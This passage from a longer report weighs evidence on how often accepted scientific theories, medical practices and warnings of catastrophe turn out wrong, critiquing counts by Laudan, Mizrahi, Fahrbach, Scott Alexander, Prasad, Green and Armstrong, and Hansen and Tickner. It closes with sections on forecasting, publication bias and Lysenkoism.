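Mizrahi concludes that the graveyard of theories may be a philosophers' myth. His samples are hard to reconcile with Laudan's ratio, and choosing at random is an improvement, but he chose from books that favour surviving theories. People buy a dictionary of chemistry to look up current chemistry, so its editors have little reason to include theories that nobody holds. Mizrahi notes that the dictionaries do include some discarded theories. A blog post, *A few thoughts on Moti Mizrahi's "The Pessimistic Induction"* (2015), suggests checking whether the percentages change when only the historical companion is used, which would be easy. The post adds that even a 15% failure rate is awkward for realists who think that the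 success of a false theory would be a miracle.

Many entries in the later sample are not theories in the ordinary sense. The 32 accepted ones include "atom", "molecule", "oxidation" and "enzyme". Five of them are "ion", "ion pair", "ion atmosphere", "radical ion" and "counterions", so one surviving idea counts five times. Scientists also still use the word "atom", though they have abandoned the theory that atoms are indivisible. Mizrahi answers this kind of objection by arguing that a word can keep referring to the same thing while scientists change their minds about it. That may be right, but it makes the test for survival much easier to pass.

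Some of the verdicts are also odd. Mizrahi listed "jumping genes", stretches of DNA that move from one place in the genome to another, as debated. Biologists accepted them decades ago, and Barbara McClintock won a Nobel Prize in 1983 for discovering them. He listed "epigenesis" as abandoned, but the idea, that an embryo's parts form gradually instead of being there in miniature from the start, is broadly correct. Correcting both would give 34 accepted, 2 abandoned and 4 debated, so the mistakes slightly weaken his own case.

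The more serious problem for anyone interested in fringe ideas is that his categories don't record whether an idea started on the fringe. Many geneticists ignored McClintock's discovery in the 1950s, and most physicists rejected Einstein's particles of light until the 1920s. Yet the sample lists "photon" only as accepted, next to ideas that hardly anyone ever opposed.

The samples are also small. If 3 of 40 entries are failures, the true share in those books could easily be anywhere from 2% to 20%.

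Mizrahi's other evidence is weaker. He found 32 things that scientists currently believe in among 50 search results from life science articles, and 42 among 50 from physics. He contrasts these numbers with the 12 he counts on Laudan's list. But Laudan could have made his list longer, and articles from the 1980s onwards naturally discuss what scientists believed at the time. Mizrahi also counts the multiverse as current in the physics list, though he had classed it as debated in the dictionary sample. Finally, he notes that phlogiston and caloric each lasted about a century or less, while oxygen and molecules have lasted more than two centuries. That is fair evidence that some ideas are stable, but he picked those examples by hand.

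### Was most science done recently?

Fahrbach, in *Pessimistic Meta-Induction and the Exponential Growth of Science*, argues that Laudan's examples are unrepresentative because they are so old. The number of journal articles published each year has doubled every 15 to 22 years for three centuries. If scientific work doubles every d years, the share of all work so far that is more than t years old is:

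2^(−t/d)

If the amount of scientific work doubles every 20 years, only an eighth of all the work done by 2010 was more than 60 years old. Fahrbach more cautiously estimates that at least 80% of all scientific work dates from after 1950 and at least 95% from after 1915. Scientists had abandoned every theory on Laudan's list more than a century before Fahrbach wrote, so all of Laudan's examples come from the first 5% of scientific work. Fahrbach thinks the best theories have hardly changed since then, and expects them to last.

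The philosopher Brad Wray replied that someone in 1890 or 1950 could have said the same thing and been wrong. The formula supports him, because when work doubles every 20 years, half of all the work ever done is always less than 20 years old. The large share of recent work therefore doesn't make the present special. Florian Müller added that extra work probably brings diminishing returns, since basic results usually take less effort than progress in an advanced field.

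There is a further difficulty, which affects Mizrahi's samples too. In a fast-growing science, most theories are young and have had little time to fail. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that the number of new theories doubles every 20 years and that scientists abandon 1% of the surviving ones each year. Every theory then fails eventually, after a century on average. With a growth rate g of about 0.035 and an abandonment rate h of 0.01, the share of all theories so far that are still standing is:

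g/(g + h) = 0.035/0.045 ≈ 78%

A random sample would therefore look much like Mizrahi's, even though every theory in it would later be abandoned. The youth of recent theories could explain why so few of them have failed, but it can't explain the survival of "molecule" or "atom", which are old.

Fahrbach's better argument, in *Scientific Revolutions and the Explosion of Scientific Evidence*, is that today's best theories, such as the atomic theory of matter and the germ theory of disease, have passed far more tests, and far stricter ones, than phlogiston did. He accepts that a realist in 1900 could have reasoned in a similar way, but only about theories with much less success behind them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly argues that it would be odd to think general relativity is as likely to be overthrown as the crystal spheres of ancient astronomy.

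Fahrbach's argument seems right, but it applies only to the best-tested theories. Most geologists believed in fixed continents until the 1960s, and most doctors blamed ulcers on acid until about 1990. Fahrbach could say that neither belief was ever as well tested as atomic theory. But then his argument gives little reason to trust an idea that specialists have accepted recently and on modest evidence, as is the case for many ideas that have just stopped being fringe.

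### Two counts by a blogger

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander made two informal counts. For *Learning To Love Scientific Consensus*, he checked the first ten entries on a popular list of scientists whose colleagues had supposedly ridiculed them before accepting that they were right. He thought the story was basically true of Bretz and of Hannes Alfvén, whose work on electrically charged gas in space went unheeded for about thirty years. He gave half a point each to Ernst Chladni, who argued that meteorites come from space, and Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar, whose theory of collapsing stars the eminent astronomer Arthur Eddington attacked. The total was three out of ten, which Alexander describes as about a third.

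Most of the others had an easier time than the list suggested. Svante Arrhenius barely got his doctorate for a theory of electrically charged atoms in solutions, but one of the world's leading chemists promptly went to Uppsala to recruit him. Even according to the list, nobody ridiculed Crick and Watson. Alexander guesses that recognition took ten years on average and very rarely as long as thirty, and he thinks concern about AI risk got a hearing about as quickly.

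Alexander worked quickly, partly from short online biographies, and another reader might score some of the ten differently. More importantly, his list of vindicated rebels leaves out the ridiculed scientists who were wrong, so his count tests only how accurate stories about persecuted geniuses are.

In *How Common Are Science Failures?*, Alexander wanted to know how likely it was that climate scientists were all wrong, so he looked for past cases in which a whole field had been. He thought of three: Lysenkoism, the false theory of heredity that the Soviet state imposed on its biologists; Freudian psychoanalysis; and behaviourism, which in its strong form denied that thoughts and emotions exist. He then supposed that there are about 50 fields of similar importance, each with room for about five major paradigms in the past century:

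3/(50 × 5) = 3/250 = 1.2%

He raised this to 2.4% to allow for three more failures he suspected but would not name, and to 3.6% in case he had noticed only half of the failures still to come.

The 50 fields and the five paradigms per field are both guesses. With 30 fields and two paradigms each, the same three failures would give a rate of 5%. The count of failures depends on what Alexander happened to remember, and a reader pointed out that two of the three came from a field he knows particularly well. If psychiatry and psychology are two of the 50 fields, they account for 10 paradigms and two failures, a rate of 20%. The other 48 fields have 240 paradigms and one failure, a rate of 0.4%. Either paradigms in the study of the mind fail about fifty times as often as those in the rest of science, or Alexander, a psychiatrist, is better at spotting failures in psychiatry.

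His criteria also exclude most errors. A case counts only if it dates from after 1900, was a fundamental paradigm of its field, and is now agreed by everyone to have been wrong. Scientists in the field must also have refused to listen to a large group, mostly outside the scientific establishment, who were arguing for the right answer for roughly the right reasons. The theory of fixed continents probably fails this last test, because the best-known supporters of drift were scientists themselves. The acid theory of ulcers fails it too, since no large group of outsiders was arguing that bacteria were the cause. Lobotomy is excluded because it was a treatment, not the paradigm of a field. The criteria make sense for judging amateur critics of climate science, but they make 1.2% far too low as an estimate of how often accepted ideas are wrong.

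### Medical practices that failed a test

Medicine allows a firmer count because doctors sometimes run trials of treatments they already use. *A Decade of Reversal* (Prasad et al., 2013) reviewed all 2,044 original articles that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published from 2001 to 2010. Of these, 1,344 tested a medical practice, and 363 of those tested one that was already established. Among the 363, 146 (40%) contradicted the established practice, 138 (38%) supported it and 79 (22%) were inconclusive. For example, injecting cement into fractured bones of the spine was a common treatment for pain until two trials in 2009 found that it worked no better than a sham procedure.

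The 40% figure may not apply to medicine as a whole. Trials are expensive, so researchers tend to test practices they have some reason to doubt, not ones like setting a broken leg. A leading journal may also prefer surprising results.

In a larger review in 2019, Diana Herrera-Perez, Prasad and colleagues examined more than 3,000 randomised trials in three leading journals and found 396 reversals, or about 13%. This is much lower than the 2013 figure because the denominator includes trials of new treatments as well as established ones. Calculated in roughly the same way, the 2013 figure would be 146 out of 1,344, or 11%.

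A 2005 study by John Ioannidis examined individual findings instead of practices. Ruhmkorff reports that it followed clinical studies with more than 1,000 citations each. Later, stronger studies contradicted 16% of them and found that another 16% had overstated the effect at least twofold. Nobody had retested 24%, so about 41% of the retested findings were contradicted or overstated.

Ruhmkorff points out that the scoring depends on which study comes first. If one study finds that a drug lowers cholesterol by 65% and a later one finds 10%, the first counts as refuted, but if the 10% study comes first, the later result counts as confirming it. He also warns against applying the 41% to anything except early findings, because it comes from studies that were among the first on their question. A failed treatment also doesn't usually disprove the theory behind it. For example, doctors still accepted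 that hormones exist after trials showed that hormone therapy does not protect older women from heart disease.

### What a direct count would need

To measure how often fringe ideas that became mainstream were correct, someone would have to list the ideas that specialists rejected at some date, without looking at what happened next, find out which of them specialists later accepted, and check after several decades how many the evidence still supported. None of the counts above was made this way.

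| Count | What it samples | Result | Why it does not measure ideas that began as fringe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laudan | Successful theories, chosen because they were false | 6 failures for each success, by his guess | Most were orthodox for a long time, and he ignored how they began |
| Mizrahi, 2013 | 40 of 124 uses of "theory" in reference works | 15% abandoned | Survivors are over-represented, and early rejection is not recorded |
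| Mizrahi, later paper | 40 of 1,046 reference-work entries | 7.5% abandoned | Same problem, and many entries are basic concepts |
| Fahrbach | Known changes of theory, set against the volume of scientific work | Hardly any among the best theories since about 1950 | Covers only the best-tested theories, whatever their origins |
| Alexander, mavericks | The first 10 names on a list of vindicated scientists | About a third fit the story | Leaves out everyone who was ridiculed and wrong |
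| Alexander, failures | Major paradigms since 1900, from memory | 3 of about 250 (1.2%) | Counts fields that ignored correct outsiders, and guesses the total |
| Ioannidis, 2005 | Highly cited early clinical findings that somebody retested | 41% contradicted or at least halved | Single findings, most of them never fringe |
| Prasad and colleagues, 2013 | Established medical practices tested in one journal | 40% reversed | Practices that researchers chose to test, mostly with conventional origins |
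| Herrera-Perez and colleagues, 2019 | Randomised trials in three journals | 13% were reversals | Same problem, and the total includes trials of new treatments |

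## How often warnings of catastrophe prove false

Two research teams that tried to count how often warnings of harm are false got results that look incompatible, but they were counting different things. One team examined 26 environmental alarms and judged all of them false. The other examined 88 supposed false alarms and found that only 4 were false. Both teams had firm views about regulation.

### Twenty-six out of twenty-six

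Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong, who study forecasting methods, wanted to predict how the alarm over global warming would end by looking at how similar alarms had ended. They collected 71 examples from the literature and from experts. *The Global Warming Alarm* (Green 2011) reports that 26 of these met three conditions: somebody had forecast a human catastrophe caused by human effects on the physical environment; experts, politicians and the media had endorsed the forecast; and people had called for strong action. Green and Armstrong concluded that none of the 26 forecasts was accurate. Governments acted in 23 of the cases, and in 20 the action did harm.

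Experts had endorsed all 26 warnings, so they were mainstream in the sense used here, and the result would count strongly against such warnings if the judgments were right. Some judgments are right, since the national degeneration that eugenicists feared and the famines that Ehrlich forecast did not happen. But the list also includes leaded petrol, asbestos, passive smoking and the ozone hole. Lead from petrol harmed children's brains, and asbestos still kills many thousands of people a year. Other entries barely fit the conditions. Radon is a natural gas, and nobody expected listeria in cheese to cause a catastrophe.

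Armstrong, Green and Soon (2011) describe the scoring in *Research on Forecasting for the Manmade Global Warming Alarm*, their testimony to a committee of the US Congress. Green and Armstrong each scored the alarms separately. A forecast got +1 for accuracy if it was right, 0 if there was little or no effect, and −1 if the effect went in the opposite direction. They called the findings preliminary, had short descriptions of only nine cases ready, and hoped that outside experts would later do their own scoring. The description of the DDT alarm cites two sources, one of which calls the case against DDT "scientific fraud". *Forecasting global climate change* (2015) still gave the same total.

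Armstrong also told the committee that he and his colleagues had begun looking for similar alarms after concluding that concern about global warming came from "an anti-scientific political movement". He asked Congress to stop funding climate research. The two people who did all the scoring held these strong opinions, which may have biased the count but don't show that it is wrong.

In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, the statistician Andrew Gelman liked the general approach but thought the execution "disturbingly flawed". He looked up the two entries he knew something about. Green and Armstrong had given radon −1, which on their scale means that radon in homes prevents cancer. Gelman had worked on radon for years, and the usual estimate he knew of was several thousand extra cancers a year in the United States. They had also given −1 to the claim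 that electrical wiring causes cancer, which he thought should be 0 because the consensus is that wiring has no effect. He also thought both were poor comparisons for global warming, because even the people who raised those alarms thought the harm was limited.

At most 19 of the 26 alarms (73%) were false if we reclassify only leaded petrol, asbestos, passive smoking, acid rain, ozone loss, radon and mercury in fish as real dangers.

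### Four out of eighty-eight

In 2001 the European Environment Agency published a volume of case studies about early warnings that governments wrongly ignored. The editors had asked industry for examples of the opposite mistake, unnecessary precaution, but received none they could use. For a later agency study, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner looked for such examples. They searched for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, most of them in a handful of books.

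They then checked each case against reviews by bodies such as the World Health Organization. A case counted as a false positive only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
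| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Avoiding one risk creates another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false positives were warnings about food irradiation, a corn disease that American officials wrongly expected to ruin a second harvest, and a swine flu epidemic that never came.

In an article for Cambridge Network, the Scientific Alliance, a British group critical of precautionary regulation, objected that under this definition a warning can be false only if a government acts on it. The scare over the MMR vaccine and autism lowered British vaccination rates, and large studies found no link between the two. Yet Hansen and Tickner do not count the scare as a false positive, because health authorities went on recommending the vaccine. (The Scientific Alliance wrongly says that Hansen and Tickner left the question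 open.) Their definition is reasonable for judging regulators but poor for judging the people who give warnings.

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner first published the count in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). Cox replied in *Regulatory False Positives* (2007) that they had used questionable criteria to label many highly uncertain risks as real.

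Hansen and Tickner's result depends heavily on how cases are classified. Counting all 11 unregulated alarms as false raises the total from 4 to 15 of the 88, or 17%. That is slightly too high, since one of the 11 is the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that caused serious infections. If all 32 uncertain cases also proved false, the total would be 47, or 53%. Hansen and Tickner, who favour precaution about as firmly as Armstrong opposes it, accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently. But they are confident that real false positives are rare, and they conclude that fear of them is "misplaced".

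### Same hazards, different verdicts

Several hazards appear on both lists.

| Hazard | Armstrong and colleagues | Hansen and Tickner |
|---|---|---|
| CFCs and the ozone layer | False alarm | Real |
| Acid rain | False alarm | Real |
| Radon in homes | False alarm | Real |
| Mercury in fish | False alarm | Real |
| Passive smoking | False alarm | Real for lung cancer |
| Electromagnetic fields | False alarm | Uncertain |
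| Mad cow disease | False alarm | Uncertain |

Hansen and Tickner have a much stronger case on the first five. Green and Armstrong seem closer to the truth on electromagnetic fields, though their score of −1 is too extreme.

Part of the disagreement is about the size of the harm. An American government programme reported in 1996 that acid rain had damaged some sensitive forests, especially spruce and fir high in the eastern mountains, but that most forests showed no known harm. Warnings that acid rain was harmful were therefore correct, but forecasts of dying forests everywhere were not. Mad cow disease did spread to people, but it has killed only about 230 worldwide, while one projection had allowed for more than 100,000 deaths in Britain alone. This report counts a warning as a false alarm if the danger was far smaller than stated, so whether mad cow disease was a false alarm depends on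 which forecast one scores.

The dispute over mercury in fish is partly about dietary advice. PJ Media's *Past Alarmism and the Future of Manmade Global Warming* (2011) argues that alarmists wrongly assumed that very low doses have effects similar to those known from high doses, and frightened mothers away from a healthy food. Even if this criticism of the advice is right, mercury is still poisonous, and eating enough of the wrong fish can harm people.

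The CFC case is different because governments phased CFCs out after the warning. If we count a warning as false whenever the disaster never arrived, we will count every warning that prevented a disaster as false. Green and Armstrong say that none of the 23 government interventions on their list was effective, which is hard to believe of the bans on CFCs and leaded petrol.

### Why neither figure is a base rate

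Cases for a count of false warnings, like those for a count of fringe ideas, must be chosen without regard to how they turned out. Hansen and Tickner included only cases that somebody had already called false alarms, which leaves out dangers nobody disputes, such as thalidomide, the drug that caused severe birth defects. Their figure of 4 in 88 therefore measures how often people are right when they call a warning a false alarm, much as Alexander's check of ten ridiculed scientists measured how accurate the stories about them were.

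Green and Armstrong asked for cases that resembled the alarm over global warming. People tend to think of famous cases, and someone who considers global warming a false alarm may think first of other false alarms. Cases collected this way can't include the many warnings, false or true, that everyone has forgotten.

A third count avoids some of these problems. Mazur's book *True Warnings and False Alarms* examines 31 public controversies about the health risks of technology between 1948 and 1971, taken from a list Edward Lawless published in 1977. Lawless chose them because they were controversial, and Mazur judged them a generation later, when more evidence was available. According to a Resources for the Future article about the book, also titled *True Warnings and False Alarms*, 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 (42%) were false.

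Hansen and Tickner took several cases from Mazur's book and judged two of them, mercury in fish and monosodium glutamate, to be real risks. If they are right and Mazur had counted both as false alarms, his total of false alarms falls to 11 of 31, or 35%. The sample is small, so even with perfect scoring the true rate for such controversies could easily be anywhere from 25% to 60%. Mazur's figure is still the most useful of the three, but it applies to health hazards that were already in the news, and few of those threatened a whole society.

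### Forecasts of the end

Rode and Fischbeck (2021), in *Apocalypse now?*, looked at more extreme warnings, collecting 79 forecasts of apocalypse connected with climate change. By the end of 2020, the dates of 48 had passed without the predicted event happening. The other 31 were not yet due.

The record of 48 failures out of 48 is not conclusive, because no such list could contain a correct forecast of human extinction. If one came true, nobody would be left to record it. Rode and Fischbeck note that people observe apocalyptic forecasts "only in their failure". Any list of extinction forecasts will therefore contain only failures and forecasts that are not yet due, however good the forecasters were. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect, a kind of selection bias that arises because certain outcomes would remove the observers.

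It doesn't follow that survival tells us nothing. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could not have observed anything else, but he would still be right to suspect that they meant to miss. Suppose that in 1950 someone thought two views of nuclear weapons equally likely. On one, the chance of human extinction by 2000 was 50%, and on the other it was 1%. Survival had a probability of 50% on the first view and 99% on the second, so the probability of the gloomier view should fall from one half to:

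0.50 ÷ (0.50 + 0.99) ≈ 34%

Some philosophers would keep the probability of the gloomier view at one half, because only survivors can ask the question. John Leslie's example of a prisoner who survives a firing squad seems a good reason to disagree, since the prisoner can still treat his survival as evidence that the shooters meant to miss. But even if Leslie is right, fifty years of survival only lowers the probability of the gloomier view to about one in three.

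The selection effect also applies only to forecasts of catastrophes that would leave few or no witnesses. A famine or a flooded city would leave plenty, so the effect can explain few of the failures among the 48 climate forecasts. People can also observe near misses, whether or not anyone would have survived the catastrophe itself. In 1983 a Soviet early warning system reported an American missile attack, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly decided that it was a false alarm. Incidents like this are evidence about how likely a nuclear war was.

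### Bertrand Russell's three outcomes

In his 1950 essay *The Future of Mankind*, the philosopher Bertrand Russell predicted that one of three things would happen by the end of the century, "unless something quite unforeseeable" prevented it. Human life would end, civilisation would collapse into barbarism after an enormous loss of population, or a single government would rule the world and hold all the major weapons. None of these happened.

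We know that Russell's argument failed because, if it had been sound, everyone alive in 2000 would have been living in barbarism or under a world government, and nobody was. People who discuss him as a precedent sometimes object that this is another selection effect, since nobody would be reading his essay if he had been right about extinction. But two of his three outcomes would have left survivors to observe them.

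A weaker form of the objection does work. Suppose, for illustration, that in 1950 the chances were 40% for extinction, 10% for barbarism, 30% for a world government and 20% for something else. Russell's prediction that one of the first three would happen then had a 20% chance of being wrong. But people survive in only 60% of cases, so survivors would find him wrong a third of the time (20 cases out of 60). Survivors who judge forecasters of doom by their record will therefore be somewhat too hard on them.

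UnHerd (2021) lists possible reasons for Russell's mistake, including deterrence, the collapse of the Soviet Union, the difficulty of building a whole nuclear arsenal, and luck. Fear of nuclear war may also have made governments more careful. UnHerd also questions whether muddling through was really "unforeseeable" in 1950. This doubt is reasonable, because hardly anything could have proved Russell wrong if ordinary caution and luck count as unforeseeable.

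In February 1958 Russell gave humanity an even chance of still existing in 40 years, according to a news report reprinted in International Socialist Review (1958). Humanity survived to 1998, but that is only weak evidence against a 50% forecast. In *The Last Essay*, in 1967, he thought it "practically certain" that the next serious war would exterminate the human race. If a serious war means an all-out war between nuclear powers, none has happened, so that forecast is untested.

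### "This will happen" and "this has a 10 percent chance"

One quiet outcome refutes a forecaster who said that a disaster would certainly happen by a given date. It hardly affects one who gave a 10% chance, because that forecaster expected nothing to happen nine times out of ten. A fair comparison between them needs a scoring rule. A common one is the Brier score, which for each forecast is:

(p − x)²

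Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The table gives the average scores of three people who made forecasts about the same 20 dangers.

| Probability given to each danger | None happens | Two happen |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.90 |

The person who was sure of disaster scores terribly either way. The other two score nearly the same, so a list of 20 dangers barely helps in choosing between someone who dismisses every warning and someone who takes each one fairly seriously. Ignoring a real disaster can do far more harm than the small difference in their scores suggests.

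The swine flu warning of 1976 was reasonable but proved false. Early that year a new flu virus, similar to the one that killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919, infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey. As far as anyone knew, no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. The flu never spread, and officials stopped the programme after about 40 million people had received the vaccine, because it seemed to be causing a rare nerve disease. By then they had reports of 107 cases, including six deaths.

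The flu pandemic of 1968 cost the United States about $3.9 billion. If the vaccine could have prevented a similar loss, the $135 million programme was worth its price as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 3.5% (135 ÷ 3,900). Lawsuits and other expenses brought the bill to roughly $220 million, which raises the threshold to about 6%. Somebody who thought the chance was 10% could have sensibly supported the programme, and the absence of a pandemic that winter would not have proved them wrong. It would still have been better to make the vaccine and store it until the flu reappeared, if doctors could then have given it quickly enough. One member of the government's advisory committee suggested this, but the committee never properly discussed it.

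Forecasts that give a probability such as 10% may also be less likely to reach the public. Rode and Fischbeck found that apocalyptic forecasts that mentioned uncertainty had a smaller presence online, and that scientists mentioned it far more often than other people did. The best-remembered warnings are therefore likely to come from the most confident forecasters, who are also the easiest to prove wrong. A list of famous failed warnings probably makes careful forecasters look worse than they were.

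### What a clean record can rule out

If n independent dangers each have probability p of happening, the chance that none happens is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 20 dangers at 10% each, this is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

| Probability of each danger | None of 1 happens | None of 20 happens | None of 48 happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 82% | 62% |
| 5% | 95% | 36% | 9% |
| 10% | 90% | 12% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 1 in a million | Practically never |

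If 20 dangers each had an even chance of causing a catastrophe, it would be very surprising if none did, and if each had a 10% chance, it would be mildly surprising. Statisticians usually reject a hypothesis if it gave the observed result less than a 5% chance. By that standard, 20 warnings with no catastrophe rule out a risk above about 14% each, and 48 rule out a risk above about 6%, but neither number comes close to ruling out a 1% risk.

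These limits hold only if the dangers are independent, and Rode and Fischbeck's 48 forecasts are not. They all concern the same climate, and many of the forecasters probably shared assumptions. If the climate is less sensitive than they assumed, the forecasts will fail together. In the extreme case, all 48 amount to a single test, and a catastrophe with a 10% chance of happening would not happen 90% of the time. The forecasts must be equivalent to somewhere between one and 48 independent tests, but nobody knows how many.

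The calculation also assumes that every danger is equally likely. Suppose that 19 of 20 dangers are imaginary and the last has a 50% chance of happening. Half the time, none of the 20 would happen, and the average risk would be only 2.5%. Someone who relied on that average would badly underestimate the one real danger. The same problem arises when people cite failed predictions of apocalypse as a reason not to worry about AI. Even if the average risk behind past warnings was low, a new danger could be imaginary or quite likely, so one has to look at the evidence for that particular danger.

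## Whether the route to acceptance predicts truth

An idea's route to acceptance helps predict whether it is true only to the extent that true ideas take that route more often than false ones do. Geologists accepted continental drift after surveys of the sea floor, while American states took up sterilization partly because it was cheaper than keeping people in institutions. Examples like these suggest judging an idea by whether it won acceptance through evidence or through money or politics. That test would be very useful, because an onlooker can often see how an idea is spreading long before anyone can tell whether it is right.

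### Experiments, instruments and predictions

A decisive experiment should favour true ideas, because false ones usually fail it. If a test supports 80% of true ideas and 5% of false ones, a true idea is 16 times as likely to pass. New instruments help similarly, because they let people check claims they could previously only argue about.

Instruments can also mislead. In experiments published in 1748, John Needham boiled gravy in sealed containers and then saw what looked like tiny living creatures in it, which suggested that life could arise from dead matter. Lazzaro Spallanzani repeated the experiment and saw nothing. Spallanzani was right, but Frost-Arnold points out in *How to be a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist* that he had the worse microscope. Needham's microscope could show bacteria jostling in the liquid, a movement that makes even lifeless particles look alive. A third investigator,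 who also had a better microscope than Spallanzani, sided with Needham.

Frost-Arnold thinks that past scientists often reasoned well from misleading evidence. Ancient astronomers rejected the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun because the stars did not appear to shift over the year, and nobody detected the shift until 1838. He considers the early rejection of Wegener's theory of continental drift another example. He picked these cases because the scientists were wrong, so these cases can't show how often evidence is misleading.

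Several independent lines of evidence are less likely to support a false idea, because they would all have to be wrong in the same direction. If each of three methods has a 10% chance of wrongly supporting a false idea, all three will do so once in 1,000 times. This assumes that the errors are unrelated, which was not true of the geneticists who all relied on Goddard's data. Miller's *When is consensus knowledge based?* describes an extreme case from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, in which a guru's followers believe whatever the guru says, so their agreement is no extra evidence that the guru is right.

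Successful predictions are also evidence that an idea is true, though false theories have made some impressive ones. *The misleading evidence that fooled scientists for decades* (Vickers, 2018) describes how Johann Friedrich Meckel predicted in 1811 that human embryos would have gill slits, because he believed that humans develop through the stages of less perfect animals, such as fish. In 1827 researchers found slits that looked like gills, but embryos have them because humans and fish share an ancestor. In 1916 Arnold Sommerfeld, who thought electrons travelled round the nucleus in elliptical orbits, derived an equation for the detailed pattern of colours in hydrogen's light. Paul Dirac derived the same equation in 1928 from modern quantum theory, in which electrons have no such orbits.

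Vickers calls such cases rare and says that radically false theories usually make false predictions. That seems right, but a good prediction may support only part of a theory. *Second Level Evidence for Future Proof Science* argues that scientists may learn which part mattered only later, when another part turns out to be false.

### Missing negative results

Evidence can also mislead because researchers publish only some of it. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson et al., 2016) models a field that keeps testing a claim until its members are confident enough to accept or reject it. The members update their beliefs correctly on each published result, but they don't allow for unpublished ones.

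Suppose, as before, that a test supports 80% of true claims and 5% of false ones. Each positive result then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.80/0.05, or 16, and each negative result multiplies them by 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21. If 100 laboratories test a false claim, about 5 will get positive results and 95 negative ones, and anyone who saw all of them would reject it. But if the 5 positive results and only 5 of the negative ones appear in print, readers will multiply the odds by:

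16⁵ × 0.21⁵ ≈ 430

Researchers must publish about 9 negative results, or 9% of the negative results, to cancel the 5 positive ones. In one set of antidepressant trials that Nissen and colleagues cite, researchers published 37 of 38 positive results but only 3 of 24 negative ones as negative, or about 13%, which is barely above the 9% needed. If the tests detected only 60% of true effects, the field would need to publish about 15% of its negative results.

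Demanding more evidence doesn't solve the problem, because if journals publish negative results at less than the break-even rate, each new paper tends to make readers more confident in a false claim. In the model, readers accept nearly all true claims however often negative results are published. When negative results rarely appear, readers accept true and false claims alike, so acceptance is weak evidence of truth. Acceptance becomes a much better guide if journals grow more willing to publish negative results as a claim gains support and failures become more surprising.

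Nissen and colleagues limit their conclusion to small claims that researchers settle with one or two dozen studies. They exclude findings such as the link between smoking and cancer, which had rich opponents looking for flaws. A controversial idea may therefore get a better test than an uncontroversial one, because somebody wants to publish negative results.

### Funerals, money, politics and the press

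The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of this claim on 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. The study compared 3,076 of their narrow subfields with 31,142 similar subfields whose eminent scientists were still alive. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, and people who had never worked with the scientist published 8.6% more. These outsiders also published about 38% more papers that ended up in the most-cited 1%.

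Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a leading figure. The stars had not been blocking rivals directly. Only three of them had recently sat on the panels that award government grants, and another three had edited journals.

The study measures papers, grants and citations, not truth, and highly cited findings are often wrong. An eminent scientist's death removes an obstacle for any rival idea, true or false, so it should favour true ideas only if the newcomers then test their ideas properly. Such deaths also seem to matter less for big changes than Planck thought. Earlier studies that Azoulay and colleagues cite found little sign that established scientists are slower than novices to accept revolutionary theories. Most geologists accepted plate tectonics within a few years, while Harold Jeffreys was still alive and arguing against it.

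A grant is a good sign that an idea is true only if it pays for work that could show the idea to be wrong, rather than for promotion. The seismographs that confirmed transform faults were not funded to promote a theory of continents. The Carnegie Institution, however, paid for Davenport's family histories, in which he assumed what he was supposed to prove.

An idea's political usefulness depends on what it allows people to do, which has little to do with whether it is true. As an invented example, suppose people accept 20 of every 100 true ideas and 20 of every 100 false ones for political reasons, and accept another 60 of the true ideas but only 5 more of the false ones because of evidence.

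| Route | True ideas accepted | False ideas accepted | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| Evidence | 60 | 5 | 92% |
| Either | 80 | 25 | 76% |

Someone who knows only that an idea won acceptance should give it a 76% chance of being true. If they then learn that politics was responsible, they should return to their starting estimate of 50%, because the acceptance is no longer a reason to believe the idea, though the politics isn't a reason to doubt it either.

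Early media attention is probably weak evidence against an idea, because journalists like surprising claims, which are more often false. The cold fusion press conference took place before other laboratories could try the experiment. Coverage that follows a successful test, as much of the coverage of the ulcer bacterium did, is very little evidence either way.

### Acceptance by force

Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist from a Ukrainian peasant family, became famous in the Soviet Union in the late 1920s for soaking and chilling winter wheat seed so that farmers could sow it in spring. The treatment works, and others had described it before him. But Lysenko claimed that it greatly increased harvests, relying on questionnaires from collective farms instead of controlled trials. He also claimed that plants passed on traits acquired this way, an idea most geneticists had rejected, and he denied that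 genes existed.

Lysenko's promises suited the government. Forced collectivization had led to a famine that killed millions in 1932 and 1933. Breeders normally needed about ten years to produce a new variety of wheat, but Lysenko promised one in less than three. With Stalin's support, he became president of the Soviet agricultural academy in 1938. In 1940 the secret police arrested his most distinguished opponent, the plant geneticist Nikolai Vavilov, who died in prison in 1943.

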